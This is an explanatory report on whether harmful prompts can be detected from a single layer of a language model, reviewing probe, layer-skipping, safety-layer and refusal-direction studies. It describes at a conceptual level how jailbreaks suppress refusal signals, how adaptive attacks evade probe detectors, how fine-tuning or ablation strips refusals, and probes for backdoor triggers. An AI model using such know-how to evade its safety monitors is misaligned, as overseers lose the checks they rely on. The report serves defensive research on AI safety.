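# The security-critical layer hypothesis: detecting harmful inputs from one layer of a language model

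## What the hypothesis says and the terms it needs

A large language model writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies train the chat versions of these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. The models sometimes comply anyway, so many developers also screen prompts before the model answers them. The security-critical layer hypothesis concerns a way to do that screening with little computation.

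A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. A common mid-sized design has 32. The hypothesis is that most of the processing that recognises harmful input, or leads the model to refuse, happens in one layer or a short run of neighbouring layers. If that is right, a small detector that reads only that layer could flag a harmful prompt before the model starts to respond.

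"Security-critical layer hypothesis" is a descriptive name. No researcher appears to have proposed the hypothesis under it, and the closest works use other terms. *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes the safety mechanism of several models to "one crucial layer", while *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) identifies a segment of layers in the middle of the model. Evidence for one version of the hypothesis is easily mistaken for evidence for another, so this section defines the necessary terms and then ends with four separate claims.

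### Layers, the residual stream and the last token

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every token. A layer has two parts. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward block (also called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. If $h_l$ stands for the vectors after layer $l$, then

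$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Attn}_{l+1}(h_l) + \text{MLP}_{l+1}(h'_{l+1}),$$

where $h'_{l+1}$ is $h_l$ with the attention output already added. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps that do not matter here.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential account of this running vector, the residual stream, as a channel that layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself. The stream's value at one token after one layer is a hidden state.

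Because layers only add to the hidden state, the formula expands into a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the hidden state after layer $l$ as the original token vector plus everything layers 1 to $l$ have contributed. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. This makes it hard to locate harm recognition in a particular layer. A detector at layer 20 reads the accumulated output of twenty layers, so if it works, the signal is readable at layer 20, but an earlier layer, such as layer 9, may have written it.

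Most detectors read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position can gather information from the whole prompt. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also observes that this last token is the same for every prompt, because a chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply should begin. Its starting vector is therefore the same too, so any difference at that position between a harmful and a harmless prompt must arise inside the layers.

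"Last token" can mean the last token of the user's instruction or the last token of the template that follows it, and the difference matters. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the template tokens after the instruction and counted how often three open models still refused a standard set of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B. Some of the computation behind a refusal evidently happens on those few fixed tokens.

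A single-layer detector can also use more than one token position. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined the hidden states of all the tokens in the prompt, taken from one layer in the middle of Google's model.

### Probes and what they cost

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input and predicts a label such as "harmful". *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which remains the usual one. It computes a score

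$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The detector flags the prompt if $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Some researchers pass the score through a sigmoid function to turn it into a probability, as *NeuroBreak* (2025) does. The sigmoid keeps the order of the scores, so with a matching threshold the same prompts get flagged.

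Researchers find $w$ from labelled examples without changing the language model. One method is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probe's predictions fit the labels. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the average hidden state of the harmful prompts and that of the harmless prompts. Either way, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies along it.

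A probe appeals to developers mainly because it costs little to run. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge whether each prompt is harmful. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses hidden states that the main model computes anyway, and needs only about 4,096 multiplications and a sum for one token position. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. They report that their best probes performed comparably to Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a reading of the prompt's hidden states is also available before the model starts its reply.

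Small classifiers can also do well on standard tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a classifier that reads only the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and has 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the model's size. On three collections of harmful and harmless material, it reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The work covered one model and left testing attacks on the detector to future work.

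The large saving comes from using probes instead of a second language model, and reading one layer instead of all of them adds little to it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that stores one direction for every layer of a 32-layer model, in a total of 262 kilobytes. A single layer's share would be about 8 kilobytes, but both figures are trivial compared with the size of a second language model. A developer still has two lesser reasons to hope that one layer is enough. The detector is simpler to maintain, and if the layer is early enough, the system can drop a flagged prompt without running the layers above it.

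### How to measure a detector

Two measures recur in this research, and they can give very different impressions of the same detector.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above a threshold, which the developer sets so that the system wrongly flags only a chosen share of harmless prompts. This measure is closer to what a company experiences when it uses a detector.

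Suppose a detector gives five harmful prompts the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3. It gives ten harmless prompts the scores 8.5, 5 and 4, plus seven scores between 0 and 2. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 44 of the 50 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.88. If the developer accepts one false alarm in ten harmless prompts, the threshold can be just above 5, and the detector catches 80% of the harmful prompts. If the developer wants no false alarms, the threshold must be above 8.5, and the detector catches at most 20%. The AUROC is 0.88 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

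Real detectors show the same gap. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on nine chat models and tested them on prompts from seven safety benchmarks. The best single-layer probes from each model had an average AUROC of 0.941, but they caught only 56% of the harmful prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate and 69% at 5%.

Even a 3% false positive rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. If a thousand of every million prompts are harmful and the probes perform as they did in the benchmark, they would catch about 560 harmful prompts and flag about 30,000 harmless ones, more than fifty false alarms for each correct one. A small rise in AUROC is therefore weak evidence by itself that a detector is usable.

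### Harmfulness, refusal and jailbreaks

In this report, harmfulness is a property of the request, and refusal is something the model does. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but there are enough exceptions that one is not a reliable proxy for the other. A model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". It may also answer a harmful request that is not disguised.

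A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The jailbreak does not make the request any less harmful. Some jailbreaks append a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to get an answer, some place the request inside an elaborate template, and some argue persuasively for answering it.

Experimenters have to score refusal and harmfulness separately. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used another model to classify whether the reply was harmful. A reply can contain no stock phrase and still be useless to a criminal, so a fall in refusals alone does not show that a model has become dangerous.

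The distinction also seems to exist inside the models. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which ordinary prompts their hidden states resembled. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of the answered harmful requests mostly resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they resembled those of harmless requests that the model had answered. The hidden state seems to reflect mainly what the user asked for at the first position and mainly what the model is about to do at the second.

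Resemblance is weak evidence, so the researchers also changed the model's hidden states directly. They computed one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, then appended a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of a harmless instruction began to flip the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This suggests that the two directions carry different information, since otherwise they should have pushed the answer the same way.

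Whether a detector reads the refusal signal or the harmfulness signal affects which jailbreaks it catches. In the same experiments, jailbreaks that used optimised strings or templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal in some cases stayed high. A probe that has in effect learned to predict refusal would miss such prompts when the model is about to answer them. A probe that reads harmfulness could also miss some jailbreaks, since some of the persuasive ones lowered that signal too.

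### The four claims

With these terms the hypothesis divides into four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

- **Separation claim:** harmful and harmless prompts differ most in the hidden states of certain layers. Researchers test this by training a probe at every layer and comparing the results.
- **Causal claim:** those layers produce the refusal, so changing them changes whether the model refuses. The test is to skip or alter a layer and count refusals.
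- **Detection claim:** reading one such layer is enough to catch harmful prompts of the usual kinds. The test is a set of new prompts and a fixed false-alarm rate.
- **Security claim:** reading one such layer is still enough when someone tries to avoid detection. The test is an adaptive attack, which means an attack designed against this particular detector.

*NeuroBreak* reports a typical result of the first sort. Its probes were trained on 3,600 prompts and checked on 400. Their accuracy was 76% in the weakest of the shallow layers and peaked at 93% in the later layers. This is reasonable support for the separation claim in that model, but it doesn't show whether the later layers play any part in refusing.

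Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set ends with a question mark and no harmless prompt does. Some layer will carry information about punctuation, and a probe on that layer will separate the two groups perfectly. Yet the model may refuse exactly as before if that information is erased. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this problem in text classifiers trained not to use a certain concept. When the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task, a probe for it did no better than chance. As the correlation between the concept and the task in the data increased, the probe became more accurate because it was picking up the task's features, even though the classifier still did not use the concept.

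Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty to training the model and the probe in two separate steps, because nothing in the second step tests what the model does with the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, then using interventions to confirm them. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding from a probe's failure that a layer does not encode the property.

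A detector may not need the causal claim, because an alarm can work whether or not the model itself uses the signal that the detector reads. Barez and colleagues discuss linear probes for models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Those probes identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. But a signal that merely accompanies harm in one collection of prompts may be missing from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost most of that accuracy on harmful prompts from other collections. The detection claim therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "of the usual kinds".

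The security claim is much stronger. A detection rate is an average over prompts collected without the detector in mind, whereas an attacker can search for prompts it misses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and each rewording of a request has an independent 10% chance of evading it. After 22 rewordings, the chance that at least one has evaded it is $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. An attacker who can see the scores, or guess what drives them, should need fewer attempts. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings went into detectors that Google now runs on Gemini, state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

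Proving the causal claim would also not show that one layer is enough to detect harmful inputs. *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* makes a causal claim about its crucial layer, but it also explains that adversarial prompts succeed because they escape detection at that layer. It recommends finding ways to engage all the layers.

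## Experiments that place refusal in one layer or a few adjacent layers

Two groups of researchers have looked for the layers responsible for refusal by both reading a model's hidden states and changing the model. One group skipped layers and concluded that a single early layer determines whether the model treats a prompt as harmful. The other strengthened some layers, froze others, and identified five to nine adjacent layers nearer the middle. Both groups tested Llama-2-7B-chat but named different layers in it. Their methods can support different conclusions.

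### Skipping one layer at a time

*Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* presents Casper, a set of tools that Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun built in 2023 to measure how much each part of a model affects its output. To test layer $l$, they copied the hidden states from the layer below straight past it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1}.$$

This deletes one layer's contribution to the residual stream and leaves the other layers running. The researchers ran each prompt through the intact model and then through the model with the layer skipped, and compared the output scores. The average absolute difference over $m$ prompts is the layer's average indirect effect, or AIE:

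$$\text{AIE}_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|N(x_i) - M_l(x_i)\right|,$$

where $N(x_i)$ is the intact model's score for prompt $x_i$ and $M_l(x_i)$ is the score with layer $l$ skipped. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a large AIE shows that the layer matters to the output but doesn't show whether it makes refusal more or less likely. For that, the researchers read the replies.

They also wanted to know whether one layer stood out from the rest. They used kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values lie far from the others:

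$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\text{AIE}_l - \overline{\text{AIE}}}{s}\right)^4.$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, $\overline{\text{AIE}}$ is the average effect and $s$ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Llama-2-13B-chat has 40 layers, and the method cannot skip the first, which leaves 39 values. Their kurtosis can be at most about 37, when one layer has a large effect and the other 38 have none.

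The researchers tested 25 benign prompts, 25 harmful prompts and 25 adversarial prompts, which were harmful requests followed by an optimised string of characters. The average kurtosis was 6.58 for the benign prompts, 3.16 for the adversarial prompts and 35.63 for the harmful prompts. The last figure is close to the maximum, so a single layer of Llama-2-13B-chat accounted for almost all of the measured effect on plainly harmful prompts. This was layer 3, the fourth layer, because Casper counts from zero. The most influential layer was layer 1, the second, in both Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-13B, a conversational model fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B.

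Zhao, Li and Sun interpret this as overfitting. In their account, safety training teaches one layer to react to the harmful prompts it has seen, without giving the model a broader understanding of harm. An adversarial prompt gets past the layer because it doesn't resemble those prompts, so they call for engaging all the layers.

The replies fit that account less well than the kurtosis does. When the researchers skipped layer 3, Llama-2-13B-chat began to refuse a harmless question about which planet is the largest, declining to give answers that were "harmful, unethical, racist". It still refused to write a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, though the score for the opening of its refusal fell from 0.998 to 0.374. If refusal depended on layer 3 recognising harm, skipping that layer should have made the model answer more harmful requests. The researchers suggest that skipping the layer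 causes the model to misjudge benign prompts, and that other layers can still identify harmful ones with less confidence, which would mean that harm recognition is not confined to layer 3.

The high kurtosis may also come from the model's certainty about how to begin a refusal. The intact model gave the opening of its refusal a score of about 0.99, and such a certain prediction will hardly change unless the disturbance is severe. The model was less certain about how to begin an answer to a benign question. In the published examples, the score for that opening was 0.30 with layer 1 skipped, 0.64 with layer 39 skipped and 0.89 with layer 20 skipped. Skipping any of many layers can shift an uncertain prediction, which spreads the effect out and lowers the kurtosis. The same early layer could therefore be equally important for every kind of prompt but stand out only on harmful ones.

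The overfitting explanation has two other weaknesses. The layer comparison did not include a version of Llama 2 from before safety training, so it cannot show that safety training created the pattern. Vicuna-13B also reacted more extremely than Llama-2-13B-chat, even though its developers had tuned it mainly for conversation. The researchers propose that Vicuna-13B is more overfitted to certain harmful prompts, but say that this needs further study.

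Inferring what a layer does from what goes wrong without it is also risky. Skipping layer 39 of Llama-2-13B-chat made the model name Earth as the largest planet, and skipping layer 4 of Vicuna-13B made it answer in Japanese. The researchers infer that layer 39 may contain facts about planets and that some of Vicuna's layers control the language of the reply. They may be right, but skipping a layer also gives every later layer an input unlike those it received in training, so the resulting mistake does not necessarily show what the skipped layer does.

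### Massive activations as another explanation

When layer 1 was skipped, Llama-2-7B-chat answered both harmless and harmful prompts with a string of zeros, and Vicuna-13B produced a string of ones. Both models could no longer write coherent text, so the experiment cannot show that layer 1 has a special role in safety.

There is a known reason why removing an early layer might do this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of the numbers in a model's hidden states are far larger than the rest. Llama-2-7B has at most four such numbers among roughly 40,000, and the largest is about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median. They occur at the first word of the text and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly after one particular layer and then stay almost constant through most of the model.

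Sun and colleagues set these massive activations to zero only at the layer where they first appear. Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on five standard question sets fell from 69% to 37%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Llama-2-13B's accuracy fell from 72% to 37.5%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, and replacing the massive ones with their average values didn't either. This shows that the model needs the massive activations to be present but doesn't use them to carry information about a particular prompt. A layer that creates them could be essential to every reply without detecting harmful inputs.

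The layers match Casper's in both Llama 2 models. Casper also tested individual positions in the hidden state, which it calls neurons, by setting them to zero. It found one unusually powerful neuron in each model, and the index numbers of these neurons match too. The table counts layers from one so that both studies' layers are numbered the same way.

| Model | Most influential layer in Casper | Casper's most powerful neuron | Layer where massive activations appear | Positions of massive activations |
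|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2nd | 2533, in the 2nd layer | 2nd | 1415 and 2533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4th | 2100, in the 2nd and 3rd layers | 4th | 2100 and 4743 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2nd | 2100, in the 3rd layer | not tested | not tested |

Casper used the chat versions of Llama 2, while Sun and colleagues ran their zeroing experiments on the base versions, which were trained only to predict text. This probably makes little difference, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in largely the same positions after chat training. *House of Cards* (2024) lists where the associated "massive weights" lie in many models. In Llama 2, they are in the second layer of the 7B model and the fourth layer of the 13B model, both before and after chat training.

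Neither study draws this connection, which is an inference from comparing their layer and neuron numbers. It fits Llama-2-7B-chat best, since the layer and the neuron both match and the model collapsed completely. It fits Vicuna-13B less well. That model is derived from Llama-2-13B and has the same powerful neuron, so its fourth layer would be expected to stand out, but Casper identified the second.

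Llama-2-13B-chat falls in between. If skipping the fourth layer removed the massive activations entirely, the model should have produced nonsense, but it wrote fluent refusals. Another Casper experiment suggests how that could happen. The researchers gradually reduced the value of neuron 2100 while the model answered a harmful prompt. Above 70% of the neuron's normal value, the reply did not change. Between about 50% and 70%, the model gave a more generic refusal. Below 50%, it wrote gibberish. Partial damage might push this heavily safety-trained model towards a stock refusal, even when the question is about planets. Measuring the massive activations while skipping the fourth layer would test this idea.

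More recent work supports the general point that a tiny change can disable a whole model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few weights that earlier research had linked to extreme activations. All five models they tested this way became much worse at predicting text. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models they chose the weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. So zeroing a large weight does not always damage a model, and the massive-activation explanation needs to be checked in each model.

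A layer-skipping experiment on refusal needs a control that tests whether the model can still answer ordinary questions without the layer. A change in refusals is informative only if it can, because otherwise the model needs that layer to answer questions in general.

### Locating a band of middle layers

The experiments in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (August 2024, later at ICLR 2025) made smaller changes to the layers. They used four chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct.

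They first measured where harmful and harmless prompts diverge. They took 100 prompts of each type and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer. They then drew 500 random pairs of harmless prompts and 500 pairs made of one harmless and one harmful prompt. They computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states in each pair, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The harmless pairs serve as a baseline, because the hidden states of two harmless questions about different topics also become less similar as the layers process them. The relevant measure is how much less similar the mixed pairs are than the harmless pairs.

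Cosine similarity is a poor ruler for small angles. Widening an angle from 5° to 10° lowers the cosine by only 0.011, while widening it from 45° to 50° lowers it by 0.064. The researchers therefore also computed the difference in angles directly. For layer $k$ they averaged

$$\angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{m}) - \angle(v^k_{n}, v^k_{n'}),$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are harmless prompts, $m$ is a harmful one and $v^k$ is the hidden state after layer $k$. In all four models this gap was close to zero in the first few layers. It opened somewhere before or around the middle, grew quickly and then levelled off. The pattern was much the same when the researchers switched from one common prompt template to each model's own.

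To narrow the rough range given by the curves, the researchers multiplied all the weights in a run of consecutive layers by a constant $\alpha$. Values above 1 strengthen those layers' contribution to the residual stream, and values below 1 weaken it. Multiplying the weights in layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, in a standard set of 520. The constant has to stay near 1. At 1.5, the same model answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about making a smile.

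Counting answers to harmful requests could not identify the exact boundaries of the layer range, because the models already refused nearly all of these requests. Strengthening layers 6 to 12 left 9 requests answered, the same number as strengthening layers 7 to 12. The researchers therefore measured over-refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. They assumed that over-refusal is a side effect of safety training and so depends on the same layers. They wrote 721 harmless queries containing verbs such as "kill" and counted how many the model refused as they widened or narrowed the strengthened range.

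Llama-2-7B-chat initially refused 169 of the 721 queries. With $\alpha$ at 1.15, the researchers first kept the lower edge of the range at layer 9 and moved the upper edge. Refusals rose from 187 for layers 9–12 to a peak of 237 for layers 9–14, then fell to 218 when they added layer 15. They then fixed the upper edge at layer 14 and moved the lower edge down. Refusals rose to 297 for layers 6–14 and fell to 189 when they added layer 5. The safety layers in this model are therefore 6–14, counting from zero.

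For Phi-3-mini, the researchers searched by both weakening and strengthening ranges of layers. Weakening layers 11 to 15 reduced refusals from 270 to 149, the largest fall of any range they tried, and strengthening the same layers raised refusals to 368, the largest rise. This is good evidence that the range has a real role in refusal in Phi-3-mini, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to reduce refusals in one case and increase them in the other.

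The exact edges of the safety-layer range are less reliable. The researchers attribute the drop in refusals at layer 5 in Llama-2-7B-chat to dilution, meaning that strengthening an unrelated layer reduces the relative weight of the safety layers. But strengthening layer 5 as well removed 108 refusals, so it clearly affects the outcome. The edge marks where strengthening another layer stops increasing refusals, which is different from where the model starts processing harmful requests. The search also started from the range that the angle curves suggested and moved one edge at a time, so it would not find a second influential group of layers elsewhere in the model.

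Even if the ranges are accurate, they are wide. The shortest is five layers, and gemma-2b's six safety layers make up a third of the model. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusals kept rising as the researchers added layers 8, 7 and 6, which suggests that several layers contribute and none dominates.

### Freezing the safety layers during further training

The same researchers then asked whether these layers matter during fine-tuning, when a developer trains the model further. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal, even when the new examples are harmless. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples, once while updating all the weights and once while freezing the safety layers so that training could not change them. They then measured the harmful rate, which is the share of the 520 harmful requests that the model was willing to answer.

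On average, the harmful rate rose by 25.53 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 3.51 points with the safety layers frozen. When the researchers instead froze the layers before or after the safety layers, the models lost about as much safety as with full fine-tuning, and sometimes more, so training fewer weights does not by itself explain the benefit.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Harmful rate before | After full fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
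|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

The last column is a useful control. Llama-2-7B-chat has nine safety layers and 17 layers after them, yet freezing the 17 did not help. Freezing an equal share of scattered neurons that earlier work had identified as critical for security didn't help either. Freezing only part of the safety range gave some protection, but less than freezing all of it. These results are much stronger evidence than the angle curves alone, and they favour a group of layers over a single one.

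Freezing the safety layers still protected the models when the fine-tuning examples were harmless in content but taught the model to begin every answer with an agreeable phrase. The harmful rate rose by 2.84 points on average with the safety layers frozen and by 58.03 points with full fine-tuning. The models also learned the new task about as well as before.

Freezing the safety layers was much less effective when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, the harmful rate with frozen safety layers was 7.9% in Llama-2-7B-chat and 8.1% in Phi-3-mini. With 200 added, it reached 68.3% and 78.8%. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 93.5% and 98.8%, so freezing still lowered the harmful rate, but most of the refusals were lost.

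The weights in the safety layers did not change in those failures, so training must have changed either the input to those layers or how later layers used their output. The safety layers evidently matter for refusal, but keeping their weights fixed does not guarantee that the model will refuse.

A transplant experiment in the same work supports a similar conclusion by testing the later layers without the safety layers. The researchers moved the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers into the corresponding base model. The hybrid lacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety layers, which are in the first half. It answered questions more sensibly than the base model but did not refuse harmful ones, so the later layers could not produce refusals alone. The frozen safety layers also could not preserve refusals when the rest of the model changed.

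The freezing test identifies weights that a developer should protect from damage during fine-tuning. It is limited evidence about where to put a detector, because a probe could work just as well at a later layer, which receives the safety layers' output.

### Whether the distinction exists before safety training

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also reports the angle comparison for the base versions of three of its models. None showed a noticeable gap between harmless pairs and mixed pairs at any layer. The researchers conclude that base models cannot tell normal queries from malicious ones, and that safety training creates the safety layers.

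Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months earlier. They trained two simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state at every layer: a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, and a neural network with one layer of 100 units. They tested base and chat models from five families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and passed 95% within the first few layers. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that models learn ethical concepts from ordinary text during pre-training, before any safety training.

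Both sets of measurements can be correct because they measure different things. The angle between two hidden states depends on all of their thousands of numbers, but a classifier can use one direction in which the groups reliably differ and ignore nearly everything else.

Suppose each hidden state at some layer has three parts at right angles to one another. The first has length 100 and is the same for every prompt. The second has length 20 and points in a new direction for every topic. The third has length 1 and points one way for harmful prompts and the opposite way for harmless ones. A linear classifier can use the third part to separate the two groups perfectly. But for prompts on different topics, the angle between two harmless hidden states is 15.94° and the angle between a harmless and a harmful one is 15.98°, a difference that would be too small to see on the published curves.

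This makes it plausible that a base model contains a small but consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and that safety training causes the middle layers to turn it into a large one. The absence of an angle gap in base models shows that the difference is small compared with other variation, but the models may still be able to distinguish the prompts.

The large gap in chat models may partly reflect the refusal the model is about to write. The safety-layers researchers found that pairs of harmful prompts stayed similar to each other through the layers, which they link to the fixed phrases each model uses to begin its refusals. The model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state, so that state will look similar before every "I cannot" and will differ from the state before an ordinary answer. A base model has not learned to refuse, which would explain why it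 shows no gap, whether or not it recognises harm.

The classifiers may have separated the prompts by something other than harmfulness. Zhou and colleagues took their malicious prompts from three published benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones, so the two groups may also differ in style, length and vocabulary. The near-chance accuracy before the first layer does not rule this out, because with a chat template every prompt ends in the same token, and there is nothing to classify until the first layer has run. An accuracy of 80% after one layer could reflect little more than word choice. The experiment shows that early layers separate these two sets of prompts, but supporting the claim about ethical concepts would require prompts that differ only in harmfulness.

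Zhou and colleagues also conclude that safety training changes the middle layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state to see which words the model would favour there. In chat models, the favoured words between roughly layers 16 and 24 had a positive tone for normal prompts and a negative tone for malicious ones. Base models lacked this pattern. Among seven chat models, those with more consistent words in the middle layers also tended to be harder to jailbreak. The correlation between consistency and jailbreak success was −0.81, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only seven models.

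They also tested the middle layers by replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 23 for a malicious prompt with the one from a normal prompt, for the first word of the reply only. The share of malicious requests that Vicuna-7B answered rose from 11% to 79%. It rose from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from zero to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B-chat. This shows that information at that position affects refusal much more in some models than in others. It doesn't show that layer 23 itself produces the refusal, because the replaced hidden state also contained everything the earlier layers had added at that position.

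### Later replications

In 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the weak-classifier test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They used 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts, training the classifiers on 70% and testing them on the rest, with five rounds of cross-validation. The classifiers separated the two groups accurately across the layers of all three models. The prompts came from different collections than those in the 2024 experiments, so the finding does not depend on one dataset. However, the sample was small, and the benign and malicious prompts still came from separate sources.

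The researchers added 100 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse, and the classifiers grouped most of them with the malicious prompts. This gives some support to the assumption behind the safety-layer search, that over-refusal and justified refusal depend on shared processing. It also counts somewhat against the view that the classifiers detect an ethical concept, because they should then have recognised these prompts as harmless. They may instead respond to dangerous-sounding words or to signs that the model is about to refuse. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because Zhang and colleagues had excluded prompts that the models would refuse from the benign training set.

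These results replicate the finding that harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate at many layers, but they do not test the boundaries of the safety layers. No independent group appears to have repeated the search for those boundaries in 2025 or 2026. The four models in the original experiments are all small and date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer with a newer or larger model would have to run the search again.

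## Whether any single layer is necessary for refusal

A layer is necessary for refusal if removing only that layer's influence stops the model from refusing. It is sufficient if the model still refuses without the influence of any other layer. A layer can have one property without the other, and the best-known experiments on refusal test neither directly.

Whether a layer is necessary for refusal depends on how much signal the other layers supply, as well as on what the layer itself does. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal exceeds 1, and three layers each add 0.4 to that signal when the prompt is harmful. The total is 1.2. If any one of these layers stops contributing, the total falls to 0.8 and the model answers, so all three are necessary. If a fourth layer also adds 0.4, the total rises to 1.6. Losing any one layer then leaves 1.2, and the model still refuses, so no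 single layer is necessary even though the first three do the same thing as before.

### A direction from one layer, removed from all of them

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at every layer, at each of the template tokens after the instruction. For each layer and token they computed the difference between the two averages:

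$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h(x) - \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h(x).$$

This vector shows how harmful and harmless prompts differ on average, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the difference. To test that, the researchers removed it by projection. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

The term in brackets measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat{r}$. Subtracting that amount along $\hat{r}$ removes this component and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. For example, if $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$, the hidden state $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$.

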